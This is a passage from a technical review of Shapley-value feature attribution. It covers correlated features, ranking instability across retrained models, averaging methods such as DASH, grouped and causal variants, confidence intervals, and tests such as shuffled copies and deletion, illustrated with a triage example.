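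The survey did not measure how often the most important feature changes, although the paper's introduction says that it changes in 68% of datasets. A dataset counts as unstable even if the only pair that flips is near the bottom of the ranking. The researchers also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to detect many borderline pairs. But chance can also push pairs over the threshold. By their own calculation, a pair that only 5% of models reverse has a 7.5% chance of counting as unstable, and a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs has many opportunities for this to happen. The survey is still good evidence that most datasets with many features have some unreliable comparisons.

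Other studies found more stability near the top of the ranking. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six types of model to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or by surface. They repeated this with 20 seeds, each of which also changed the data split. For the two tree ensembles, full SHAP rankings had an average correlation of 0.76 to 0.79 between runs, mostly because features with almost no importance kept changing places. The top five features were steadier, with an average overlap of 0.76 to 0.80, where 1 means identical sets. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports higher correlations between full rankings on elite football data, 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network.

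Changing the type of model had a larger effect. In the freight study, the average overlap between the top five features of different model types was 0.44, or roughly three shared features out of five. However, the models' average accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%, and the more accurate ones relied more on a shipment's quantity, price and weight. So some of the disagreement may come from patterns that the weaker models missed.

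### Whether conditional removal helps

When A and B always agree, conditional removal gives them equal credit under all three triage formulas, so the theorem's assumption fails.

The problem returns when A and B don't always agree. Suppose they agree in 90% of cases and the true gain from deferral is 2A + 2B + 2C − 1.5. The formulas 4A + 2C − 1.5 and 4B + 2C − 1.5 are then equally accurate, though both are slightly worse than the true formula. Under conditional removal, the formula that uses A gives global scores of 1.36 to A and 0.80 to B, while the formula that uses B reverses these scores. If A and B agree in 99% of cases, the scores are 1.04 and 0.98. The order still flips, but the difference is too small to matter. Marginal removal gives scores of 2 and 0 no matter how often A and B agree. Flip rates count large and small reversals equally, so they don't reflect this advantage of conditional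 removal.

*The Attribution Impossibility* extends the theorem to conditional removal for two features with equal causal effects and interchangeable positions in the causal structure. The order can become stable when the effects differ enough. In simulations with two correlated features, equal effects produced flip rates of 44% to 53%. With effects of 1.5 and 0.5, there were no flips in one experiment, even at a correlation of 0.95.

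It is unclear how large the difference must be. At a correlation of 0.9, with effects that differ by 0.2, the flip rate is 48% in one of the paper's tables and 0% in another. The simulations also use SHAP's interventional mode, which applies marginal removal, so they don't test conditional removal. The paper says they are not a definitive test of conditional attributions.

### First-mover bias in boosted trees

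In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, the same researchers (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) propose a reason why boosted trees in particular might give too much credit to one of two correlated features, A and B. Boosting trains trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. If an early tree splits on A, it removes part of the signal that A and B share. The researchers argue that the remaining errors slightly favor A, so later trees choose it again and A accumulates credit that could have gone to B. Another seed might start with B and produce the opposite ranking.

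Their simplest mathematical example doesn't establish this. The outcome depends only on A, and B is merely correlated with A. If that correlation is 0.9, choosing A reduces the error by 1.23 times as much as choosing B would. This ratio is the same before and after a first step that uses A, because A was the better predictor all along. The researchers acknowledge that when both features matter equally, simple linear boosting alternates between them. They attribute the bias in real models to the way trees split at thresholds, the depth of the trees and random limits on which features each tree can use.

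Their experiments are more convincing. They simulated groups of five equally important features with correlations of 0.9 and measured the share of each group's importance that went to its leading feature. That share grew as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees.

The effect seems to be smaller than the theory predicts. *The Attribution Impossibility* derives that the leading feature is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as another feature in its group, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.3 times when ρ is 0.9. In simulations, trees split on the leading feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as on the others, depending on tree depth.

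Caraker and colleagues also tested one very large model with about 15,000 trees. When the features had correlations of 0.9, its rankings were the least stable of any method they compared, with an average correlation of 0.938 between repeated runs. But its rankings were also the least stable of the four main methods when the features were uncorrelated (0.955), and it predicted less accurately than the others, so first-mover bias can't explain all of its instability.

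### Averaging attributions with DASH

If each training run favors a different feature by accident, averaging over many runs should cancel the accidents. Caraker and colleagues developed a method called DASH that does this in five steps:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings, letting each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features.
2. Keep the models whose validation score is close to the best.
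3. Choose up to 30 of these that use the features as differently as possible. The selection starts with the best model and repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen.
4. Calculate each chosen model's SHAP values in interventional mode, then average them case by case.
5. For each feature, compare how much its SHAP values vary between models with its overall importance, and flag features with a high ratio.

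The researchers compared DASH with the usual practice of explaining the best of 30 models. They also tested seed averaging, which averages SHAP values over 30 models with the same settings but different seeds. The table shows the average correlation between rankings from repeated runs.

| Data | Best single model | Seed averaging | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
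| Simulated, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast tumors | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

On the tumor data, averaging makes the ranking much more stable, mostly because it uses several independently trained models. The selection in step 3 adds little stability. Choosing models at random from those that passed step 2 gave 0.919 on the tumor data, and taking the highest-scoring models gave 0.976 on the superconductor data, better than DASH. An analyst who only wants a steadier ranking could start with seed averaging, which is simpler to set up.

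A stable ranking can still be misleading. The simulated data also made it possible to score accuracy, but the correct answer was defined as an equal split of credit within each correlated group, which is what DASH aims to produce. In a separate test, only one of two correlated features affected the outcome. At a correlation of 0.9, DASH gave the irrelevant feature 8.9% of the credit, compared with 6.8% for the best single model. At 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%. DASH's average includes models that used the irrelevant feature as a substitute for the relevant one, and the credit they give it doesn't cancel out.

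### What ties can and cannot fix

Averaging gives up completeness, because interchangeable features should end up tied. Across the three triage formulas, A, B and C each have an average share of 1. A and B should tie, since either can replace the other. But C ties with them too, although A and B together contribute 2 under every formula and C contributes only 1. If there were a third copy of A and models were equally likely to use any of the three, each copy would average 2/3 and rank below C. Analysts should therefore report a correlated group's total as well as each member's share, as *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends.

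Exact ties almost never occur in an average of real models, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring them. The paper treats two features as tied if the average difference between their scores is less than 1.96 standard errors. With enough models, however, even a tiny difference exceeds this threshold. For example, the two measures of tumor size have average scores of 0.940 and 0.901. By the paper's formula, it would take about 120 models to get their average order right 95% of the time. That order would still be a poor guide to any single model, because individual models split almost evenly on which measure ranks higher.

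The paper's test of averaging on this pair found a flip rate of 29.8% between averages of 25 models and zero between averages of 50. The zero probably means little, since the researchers had only 50 models in total and their average would be the same every time.

### The average model and the deployed model

An average over many models may not describe the deployed one. If the operator has deployed 4A + 2C − 1.5, a fault in A can change decisions but a fault in B cannot. SHAP values for the deployed formula show this difference, but the average shares of 1 and 1 do not.

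Loan decisions raise the same issue. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes a simulation of 25 models trained on applications with five correlated income features. For 43.2% of rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model. The paper recommends basing the reasons given to applicants on the DASH average. That would make the reasons consistent, but a lender could then cite a feature that its own model barely used.

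Caraker and colleagues accept much of this objection. They describe DASH as a way to audit a deployed model's explanation rather than replace it, and recommend recording the deployed model's ranking next to the average. This seems right, because a large difference between the two rankings is a sign to the operator that the ranking may change after the next retraining, and a reason for a scientist not to treat the deployed model's top-ranked feature as the only useful one. It doesn't mean that the deployed model's attributions are wrong.

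### Policies that behave the same

Retraining a policy by reinforcement learning can change its actions as well as its attributions. For example, a taxi policy might learn a different route that is just as short, and the taxi's coordinates might then have different importance scores because it drives through different squares. A change in the ranking could therefore reflect a new strategy, a change in how the policy uses the same information internally, or both.

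Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compared policies with identical behavior. They calculated the best policy for a fully specified environment and recorded its action in every state. They then trained several neural networks to imitate it, each from a different random seed. They used a program called a model checker to find every state each network could reach and confirm that the networks took the same actions throughout. The feature rankings still differed between some of these networks.

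The study measured importance by how sensitive a network's output is to small changes in each input, so its results may not carry over to Shapley values. Shapley values would depend on the rule for removing features. If two policies visit the same states equally often and always choose the same actions, SVERL's conditional removal gives each feature the same Shapley value for the choice of action under both policies. Marginal removal can give different values, because the networks may produce different outputs for combinations of features that neither policy encounters.

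Gross and colleagues trained their networks by imitation, so the study does not show how often rankings change when policies learn from rewards. Rankings could change more in that case, because a policy that happens to rely on one feature early in training may visit different states and then learn from different data. To measure this, researchers could retrain a policy many times and compare attributions only among runs with the same behavior, though few runs may match exactly in a large environment. Comparing only the states where two policies agree would not fully solve this problem, because a Shapley value for one state also depends on what the policy does in other states.

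## Methods that aim to correct for correlation and instability

Averaging attributions over many models, as DASH does, makes the feature ranking more stable, but the average may not describe the deployed model. Researchers have also tried to handle correlated features by estimating payoffs more accurately, crediting related features together, using causal knowledge and reweighting the training data. Another option is to leave the attributions unchanged and report error bars or interactions alongside them. Many of these methods change what the attribution measures, so greater accuracy alone is a poor reason to choose one.

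### Better estimates of conditional payoffs

Conditional removal uses the average output among cases that match the known features. In the triage example, an analyst can find this average by counting, because each input has only two values. With continuous features, few or no past cases match exactly, so the analyst has to estimate it.

Some methods model how the unknown features depend on the known ones, draw plausible values from that model and average the policy's outputs over them. A Gaussian model assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution. A copula model describes the dependence separately from each feature's own distribution, so it can handle skewed features if the assumed form of dependence is right. More flexible methods use decision trees or neural networks to generate the values.

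The other way is regression. The analyst trains a second model to predict the explained model's outputs from the known features alone, without generating artificial rows. One model can cover every coalition, as in FastSVERL, or the analyst can train a separate regression for each coalition. Separate regressions are usually more accurate, but with 14 features, the analyst would need more than 16,000 of them.

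*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids this training by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a table of past cases as input and predicts outcomes for new ones in a single pass, so the analyst only has to give it different columns to switch to another coalition.

The table compares TabPFN with a separate regression of the same type as the explained model. The error is the average squared difference between the estimated payoffs and the model's full prediction. Even perfect payoffs would leave some error, because a few known features can't fully determine the prediction.

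| Dataset and explained model | Ignoring dependence | Regression of the same type | TabPFN, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 features, smooth curves | 8.679 | 1.169 (2 minutes) | 1.135 (2 minutes) |
| Abalone, 8 features, smooth curves | 9.144 | 1.185 (4 minutes) | 1.142 (4 minutes) |
| Diabetes, 10 features, linear | 0.196 | 0.126 (2 seconds) | 0.125 (12 minutes) |
| Wine, 11 features, random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 (9 hours) | 0.129 (29 minutes) |

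Olsen and Christensen emphasize that TabPFN took 4 minutes on the eight-feature Abalone data, compared with about 12 hours for a neural network that generates values. The matching regression also took 4 minutes and was almost as accurate. The times come from different hardware, since only TabPFN ran on a graphics processor.

They describe TabPFN as only marginally worse where it isn't the best method, which is fair for the 14-feature Adult data but not for Wine. On Adult, its error was 0.029, compared with 0.026 for the best tree-based regression, and they report a running time of three days instead of 35. On Wine, TabPFN achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that the matching forest did. A random forest's output changes in jumps, which TabPFN reproduces less well. A policy's choice of action also changes in jumps, so tree-based regression may be safer for explaining actions.

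Gaussian and copula methods did best in a simulation with normally distributed features, but did notably worse when the researchers changed the distribution. With real data, nobody knows the true conditional payoffs, so it is hard to tell how much a wrong assumption has distorted the shares.

Sometimes the analyst knows part of the dependence exactly, for example because one database column determines another. *RelShap* uses such rules to fill in unknown features. Suppose A and B always agree in the triage example, and the analyst supplies the rule that A determines B. When A is known, RelShap fills in the matching B. When only B is known, it still draws A from A's overall distribution, because the rule runs in one direction. Two equally good models can therefore still get different explanations. When all inputs are 1, RelShap gives A, B and C a share of 1 each for the formula 4B + 2C − 1.5,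 but shares of 2, 0 and 1 for 4A + 2C − 1.5.

Correlation between time steps has to be modelled separately. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) explains models that predict a patient's survival from a series of visits, and treats each feature at each time as a separate player. Its conditional version fills in an unknown value with a linear prediction from the previous time step plus normally distributed noise. On artificial data with known attributions, this halved the typical error for one survival model, from 0.0064 to 0.0032. For another model, it doubled the error from 0.0135 to 0.0273, slightly worse than the 0.0265 from random numbers. The researchers suggest that the second model had not learned the linear relations in the data. The method also fills in values using only earlier time steps, so a known reading on Tuesday does not affect the value filled in for Monday.

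Even a perfect estimate of the conditional shares would not show which inputs the formula uses.

### Crediting related features together

An analyst can avoid dividing credit between A and B by treating them as one player. *groupShapley* (2021) applies the usual Shapley formula to groups of features, so each coalition includes all of a group or none of it. In the triage case where all inputs are 1, the group {A, B} adds 2 whether or not C is known, and C adds 1. These shares are the same under marginal and conditional removal and, if A and B always agree, for all three equivalent triage formulas. Grouping also reduces computation, since twenty features in five groups have 32 coalitions instead of about a million.

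In this example, the separate shares of A and B also add up to 2. *groupShapley* proves that the two totals agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. They can differ when groups interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if three inputs are all 1, with 0 replacing any unknown input. Scored separately, each input gets 1/3, so the first two total 2/3. If those two form a group, the group and the third input each get 1/2, because they are equally necessary.

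Group shares don't show how much each feature in a group contributes, so an operator who sees 2 for {A, B} can't tell whether a fault in B would change any decisions. Owen values divide the group's credit among its members by averaging only over orders in which each group's members are consecutive. In the three-input example, the two grouped inputs get 1/4 each, which adds up to the group's 1/2, and the third input gets 1/2. In the triage example, though, dividing the group's credit brings back the disagreement that grouping had avoided, because the Owen values of A and B are 2 and 0 under marginal removal but 1.2 and 0.8 under conditional removal.

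The result also depends on how the analyst groups the features. Suppose the analyst puts B with C because both concern other decision-makers, and leaves A alone. Marginal removal gives A a share of 2 and {B, C} a share of 1, while conditional removal gives them 1.2 and 1.8, because correlated features are now in different groups. A lender could also put gender in a large group called "personal details", which would hide its individual share.

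*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) distinguishes groups based on knowledge of the features from groups based on statistical dependence. It arranges features in a tree of nested groups and applies Owen values repeatedly to divide credit down the branches. The tree shows credit at several levels, so the analyst doesn't have to commit to one grouping. A single cutoff can easily give the wrong groups. For example, a rule that groups only features with correlations above 0.9 would separate A and B, which have a correlation of 0.8.

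*Shapley Sets* (2023) instead finds the sets by repeatedly splitting a function, and works with either removal rule. Under conditional removal, A alone adds 2 to the triage payoff and B alone adds 1.6, but together they add only 2, so their contributions can't be separated. C adds 1 to every coalition, so it can be its own set. This approach doesn't need causal knowledge, but the sets depend on the removal rule. Under marginal removal, the contributions of A and B can be separated, so the payoffs give no reason to group them.

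### Restricting the order of features

Asymmetric Shapley values use only the feature orderings in which causes come before their effects. A cause then gets credit for the information it shares with its effects, and each effect gets credit only for what it adds.

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, apply this to colorectal cancer. They assume that genes influence the tumor's stage, which in turn influences relapse, while age, gender and tumor site are related to both in unknown directions. With one feature of each kind, call them G for genes, D for disease stage and C for the rest, the allowed orders are GDC, GCD and CGD. Stage follows the genes alone in one of these and follows both other features in two. What it adds to the genes alone therefore has a weight of 1/3, and what it adds to both has a weight of 2/3. What it adds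 to the empty coalition doesn't count at all. The weights now depend on the feature, so KernelSHAP's sampling no longer works, and the researchers developed a replacement.

Their data covered 845 patients, 169 of them in the test set. They measured performance by the C-index, the proportion of comparable pairs of patients whose order of relapse a model predicts correctly. A C-index of 0.5 is chance. Their best model, a random forest, reached 0.754, and they divided the 0.254 above chance among the features.

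| Feature | Share, all orders | Share, genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumor stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumor site | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Retraining without the genes lowered the C-index only from 0.754 to 0.731. Van de Wiel and colleagues call this drop misleading, and it would mislead someone who wants to know whether genes matter for the disease. But a hospital that already records tumor stage should look at this drop when deciding whether to pay for genetic tests.

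The increase from 0.130 to 0.173 follows from counting the genes first, so it isn't evidence that genes influence stage. Most of the increase went to two summaries of the gene data, one of them a prediction of the patient's tumor stage from gene activity. The researchers warn against a causal interpretation without further assumptions.

### Replacing observation with intervention

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders and changes the payoff function instead. It sets the known features to their values, as an experimenter would, and lets the others respond according to a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which. The results equal the marginal shares if hidden common causes explain all the correlation, and the conditional shares if the features all influence one another. Users therefore don't have to make a general choice between marginal and conditional removal,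 but they do have to know why the features are correlated.

The triage example shows how a wrong causal graph can affect attributions. The table gives the shares of A, B and C when all three equal 1.

| Assumed reason that A and B are correlated | Asymmetric shares | Causal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases cause both | 1.2, 0.8 and 1 | 2, 0 and 1 |
| A influences B | 2, 0 and 1 | 2, 0 and 1 |
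| B influences A | 0.4, 1.6 and 1 | 1.2, 0.8 and 1 |

The formula and the data are the same in every row. Reversing one arrow moves 1.6 of the asymmetric credit from A to B, and the recorded values of A and B can't show which direction is right. The first row is probably the correct one here, since two separate models would both do worse on a difficult case.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) makes this kind of calculation faster by training a single causal model and using it for every explanation. The paper states that the method assumes a known graph and that its results are sensitive to errors in that graph. Errors in the fitted model can also carry over into the shares.

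*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the graph from data. It uses the PC algorithm, which tests whether features remain related once others are known, and then estimates the strength of each causal link by regression. These tests can narrow down the possible graphs but often leave the direction of some arrows undecided, as they would for A and B. In its standard form, the PC algorithm also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences two of the features, which rules out the most plausible explanation in the triage example.

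Even a correct graph of the features may not show why a particular decision happened. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without looking at her score. SHAP divides responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit, because either is enough to rule out a loan. Urbaniak and colleagues report that causal versions of SHAP can also conflict with a careful causal analysis.

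The same thing can happen in the triage system. When A and C are both yes, each gets 0.125 of the decision to defer. But suppose the software checks C, whether a specialist is free, only when the first model is confident. It would then not have read C in this case, although its outputs would be the same as if it had. No method that uses only inputs and outputs could detect the difference.

Urbaniak and colleagues handle Alice's case by changing her gender while holding fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check. She would then have received the loan, so they identify her gender as the cause. They average over many choices of which facts to hold fixed to get a graded score. The method requires a complete causal model of the decision process, including its intermediate steps. An operator who has the triage software's code could write such a model for the software, but less easily for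 the patients or customers it deals with.

### Reweighting the training data

Vent and colleagues dealt with correlation in their particle-physics network by replacing one of its inputs. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) keep the inputs and reweight the training cases. They address the problem that a random forest can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. In one of their examples, the outcome is the sum of two features with a correlation of 0.5, plus noise. An irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.8 with each of them, which gives it a correlation of 0.92 with their sum, compared with 0.87 for either relevant feature. A forest therefore often splits on the irrelevant feature instead of a relevant one.

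To make one feature independent of the others, the method gives each case the weight

weight = overall probability of the feature's value ÷ its probability given the other features

In the triage data, when A is the target, a case where A and B agree gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and a case where they disagree gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The two kinds of case then have equal total weight, which makes A and B independent. The training program recalculates the weights for each feature it considers at each split. In a neural network, it chooses one target feature for each small batch of training cases.

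The weights make the data less informative, because a few unusual cases dominate. Fröhlich and colleagues measure this by the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 triage cases, it is 360. If A and B agreed in 99% of cases, it would be 40, and if they always agreed, no weights could separate them. The method therefore limits the largest weights to keep the effective sample size above a chosen minimum, so some of the correlation remains.

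The researchers tested this on simulated data with 100 features, two of which mattered, and scored how well the importance ranking separated those two from the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. Ordinary forests scored 0.417, which is the score when an irrelevant feature ranks first and the two relevant ones rank second and third. With 5,000 cases, reweighting raised the score to 0.999 for features with three possible values but only to 0.656 for continuous ones. With 500 cases, it made no difference for the three-valued features. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed, and the share of variance explained differed by at most 0.018.

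These scores measure how much a feature's splits reduce the error, or how sensitive a network is to the feature, so the results don't show that Shapley values would improve as much. Reweighting also produces a new model, so it can't explain a system already in use, but it could help a scientist looking for relevant features or a developer who wants the next version to depend less on stand-ins.

### Confidence intervals and what they cover

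An interval around an importance score can describe different kinds of uncertainty. Whitehouse and colleagues provide intervals for the average absolute or squared SHAP value. These intervals use marginal removal and concern the true average outcome, not a particular trained model.

Whitehouse and colleagues' method requires that the feature combinations created by marginal removal also occur in the real data. If A and B always agree, the data contain no evidence of what outcome would follow when they differ. The formula for the interval also fails for a feature with no importance, because the estimated variance shrinks to zero. They suggest setting a minimum for this variance, which makes the interval wider than necessary but keeps it valid. An operator couldn't apply the method directly to the value of deferral, because the method needs a recorded outcome for each case, and no case has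 a recorded gain from deferral.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) covers a different quantity, the share of a fixed trained model's output variance that each feature receives under conditional removal. In the triage system, the variance of g is 5. A alone accounts for 4, B alone for 2.56, and the two together for 4. C accounts for the other 1. Averaging over the orders gives A 2.72, B 1.28 and C 1, compared with 4, 0 and 1 under marginal removal. One of Gnasso's simulations has exactly these values, because it also uses a correlation of 0.8 and a formula that ignores one of the two correlated features.

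In that simulation, the method correctly detected the ignored feature's conditional importance in all 60 datasets of 500 cases each. But its intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only 77% and 70% of the time for the two correlated features. In a separate test with uncorrelated features, those rates were between 91% and 96%. At a correlation of 0.9, they fell to 73% and 68%, and Gnasso reports that more data didn't solve the problem.

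When the correlation is about 0.9 or more, he recommends grouping features or using a bootstrap, which recalculates the importance on resampled data. His own results suggest doing this at lower correlations too. At a correlation of 0.6, the interval for one of the two features contained the true value only 78% of the time. Assuming the wrong conditional distributions can also make the intervals less reliable. When the method assumed a Gaussian copula but the data had a different kind of dependence, the intervals for the affected pair contained the true values 80% and 88% of the time.

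Neither interval shows how much the ranking would change after another training run, so the scores of several retrained models are worth reporting too.

### Reporting interactions

A single share can't show whether two features overlap or work together. *Faith-Shap* (2022) extends KernelSHAP's regression by adding a number for each pair of features and, optionally, for larger sets. The regression finds the numbers that best reproduce the payoffs of all coalitions, under KernelSHAP's weights and constraints. If only single features get numbers, the result is the ordinary Shapley values. The paper proves that only this method both fits the payoffs this way and satisfies extended versions of Shapley's axioms.

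For the triage case where all inputs are 1, conditional removal gives these values:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| A | 2 |
| B | 1.6 |
| C | 1 |
| A and B together | −1.6 |

The other pairs get 0. A and B each look useful alone, but the −1.6 shows that A already contains everything B contributes. Adding half of this number to each feature's value alone gives the conditional shares of 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The table is more informative than those shares because it shows that B is a substitute for A rather than a separate source of credit.

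Under marginal removal, the values are 2, 0 and 1, and no pair of features interacts. The formula only adds its inputs, so the −1.6 comes from the correlation in the data. An interaction under conditional removal is therefore not enough to conclude that the model combines the two features non-additively.

Interactions also help explain a policy's actions. Under marginal removal, A and C each raise the probability of deferral by 0.25, and their interaction is −0.25 because either is enough by itself. Their ordinary Shapley values, 0.125 each, would be the same if each feature added 0.125 independently of the other.

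However, the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features, and twenty features already have 190 pairs. Correlated features can also produce many interactions that only reflect their overlap. A fit limited to pairs can only approximate effects that require three features at once.

### Choosing a method

The table matches each method to the question it suits and gives its main added assumption.

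| Question | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| What does each feature reveal about this model's output? | Conditional Shapley values with a well-chosen estimator | The data show how the features depend on one another |
| What do several related features contribute together? | Group Shapley values | Features in different groups are nearly independent |
| How does credit divide within a group? | Owen values | The grouping and the removal rule suit the purpose |
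| How much credit does a cause get if it comes before its effects? | Asymmetric Shapley values | The causal order is right |
| How would the output change if someone set a feature and the others responded? | Causal Shapley values | The whole causal graph is right |
| Which features matter for the outcome, rather than standing in for others? | Training on reweighted data | Unusual combinations occur often enough |
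| How precisely do the data determine a true average relation or a fixed model's importance scores? | Confidence intervals for that quantity | Correlations are not too strong |
| Do features overlap, or work only in combination? | Faith-Shap | Interactions beyond the chosen size are small |

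## Tests of whether an attribution is right

An analyst still has to check whether an attribution method's numbers support the intended conclusion, and there is rarely a known correct attribution to compare them with. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity price can be checked against the actual price, but nothing that happens tomorrow will show whether temperature deserved 40% of the credit for the forecast.

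If a model has few features, an analyst can easily check the arithmetic by computing every coalition's payoff and comparing the exact Shapley values with a faster method's estimates. But exact calculations with different removal rules can still give different values, as they do for B (the second model's disagreement) in the triage example. The available tests therefore check narrower claims, such as whether a feature received more credit than noise would have.

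### Comparing a feature with a shuffled copy

*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, from November 2026, measures how much SHAP credit a meaningless feature can receive. Its data cover 199 mutated protein fragments from tumors, 129 of which provoke an immune response, the outcome vaccine designers want to predict. The models receive seven features, including the gene each fragment comes from and the HLA allele, the version of the molecule that displays the fragment on the cell's surface. The data include 31 alleles, with about six fragments for each, and 173 genes, most of which appear only once.

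The researchers trained twelve types of model, and SHAP gave contradictory rankings:

| Type of model | Gene's share of SHAP total | HLA's share of SHAP total |
|---|---|---|
| Five types with separate weights for each gene | 68.7% to 81.7% | 8.4% to 14.3% |
| Six tree-based types | 0% to 3.7% | 36.9% to 59.7% |
| Nearest neighbors | 20.4% | 23.2% |

A retraining ablation suggested that HLA mattered more than the gene. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over the twelve types, it was 0.719 with all the features, 0.714 without the gene, and 0.629 with both the gene and HLA removed. With HLA alone, it was 0.686.

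To find out where the gene's credit came from, the researchers shuffled the gene, HLA and tumor-type labels among the fragments and left the outcomes in place. Each gene kept its frequency but lost any connection to the immune response. They refitted every model and recalculated the SHAP values, and repeated this five times. In four of the five model types with separate gene weights, the real gene column received 0.98 to 1.04 times the share of credit that its shuffled version did. The fifth, a support vector machine, had a ratio of 1.45, but its shuffled runs varied so little that they drew no conclusion from it. The HLA result held in all six tree-based model types, where the real column received 2.3 to 4.3 times as much credit as the shuffled one.

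SHAP may have described the models correctly, although the paper presents the gene result as a failure of SHAP. A model with a separate weight for a gene that appears once can fit that weight to a single fragment's outcome, and its output then depends on the gene. The researchers also calculated SHAP on the same 199 fragments they used to fit the models, so memorized outcomes counted towards importance. The mistake would be to conclude that the gene helps predict the response to a new fragment.

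A feature can also fail this test and still be useful. In linear discriminant analysis, the most accurate model type by balanced accuracy, HLA's share was no larger than that of its shuffled version. But after the gene was removed, also removing HLA lowered the model's balanced accuracy from 0.713 to 0.649. The test compares percentages of a total, and the gene accounted for most of that total in both the real and the shuffled runs, so HLA's share could change little.

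Five shuffles are also too few for a strict test. A meaningless column has a one-in-six chance of scoring higher than all five of its shuffled versions, and reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 shuffles. HLA's lead is still credible because it is large and agrees with the ablation. But passing the test shows only that a feature's credit depends on a real pattern in the data. B would pass under conditional removal even though the triage formula never uses it, because shuffling B destroys its relation to A (the first model's low confidence).

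### Deleting features in order of importance

In a deletion test, the analyst removes features from a case in order of attributed importance and watches the model's output. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. Because the trained model stays the same, the analyst has to fill in the deleted values, which again requires choosing a removal rule.

The triage case where all inputs are 1 shows how much this matters. Marginal and conditional Shapley values both give the order A, C, B, where C means that a specialist is free. The table shows the average g after one deletion and after two. Before any deletion, g is 4.5.

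| Order of deletion | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 2.5, then 1.5 | 4.1, then 3.1 |
| C, A, B | 3.5, then 1.5 | 3.5, then 3.1 |
| A, B, C | 2.5, then 2.5 | 4.1, then 2.5 |

Under marginal removal, removing features in the order A, C, B makes g fall faster than any of the other five orders. Under conditional removal, the same order is the second worst, because B still indicates that A is probably 1 after A is removed. The conditional Shapley values therefore do badly on a deletion test that uses their own removal rule, although the same order did best when features were added. If the analyst tracks the action instead of g, the test is uninformative, because the average of g stays above zero and the system always defers.

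Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, used a deletion test to compare two backgrounds for explaining a neural network's predictions of death within fifteen years for older men. When the background was the general population, age and sex had large attributions. When it was other older men, sex had none and physical activity had a larger one. The researchers then deleted features by replacing them with the average for older men, and the attributions based on the older-male background performed much better. This is partly because the test fills in values from the same group. The researchers reasonably describe the test as a check on how well the attributions compare older men with one another.

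A deletion test can fail to reveal a fault in an attribution when both use the same reference value. In the same paper, an image classifier's dark pixels received little credit when the reference was an all-black image, and much more when it was a set of 1,000 training images. A deletion test that painted pixels black would not reveal the problem, because painting a black pixel black changes nothing.

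Deletion tests also check only the order of the shares. Multiplying A's share by ten would leave the result unchanged.

### Planting a known answer

Researchers can test an attribution method on a model they wrote themselves, because they know which inputs it uses. The triage formula, for example, ignores B, so a method meant to find the inputs the formula uses should give B an attribution of zero. Marginal removal passes this test. Conditional removal fails it, but conditional removal is meant to measure the information an input carries, not whether the formula uses it.

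Planting a pattern in the data and training a model on it is riskier, because the model may learn something else. In the subscription example in SHAP's documentation, Dillon and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers and gave advertising a coefficient of zero in the formula for renewal. Advertising still had one of the three highest SHAP scores in the XGBoost model they trained. Advertising spending was closely related to two features that did affect renewal, so the model used it as a summary of both. Someone who treated zero as the correct answer would count its score as a SHAP error, even though the model had learned to use advertising. Before scoring an attribution, the tester has to confirm that the trained model uses the planted rule, for example by changing one input at a time and checking the output.

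Planting a fault in the data can show whether an attribution would help someone notice it. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a model of mortality on US health surveys from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on later surveys. In two of the three later survey cycles, they changed the weights from kilograms to pounds. The SHAP values for the predictions kept roughly the same shape as in training, so the fault was hard to see. The researchers then explained the model's error on each person instead of its prediction. Among people who had died, weight received unusually large shares of the error, because the model treated higher weight as protective and underestimated their risk. Among survivors the fault was still hard to see, because the false weights pushed the predictions in the right direction.

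This is useful evidence about one kind of fault, but the same method might miss a different fault or work less well on a larger model with more complex logic.

### Rebuilding the policy

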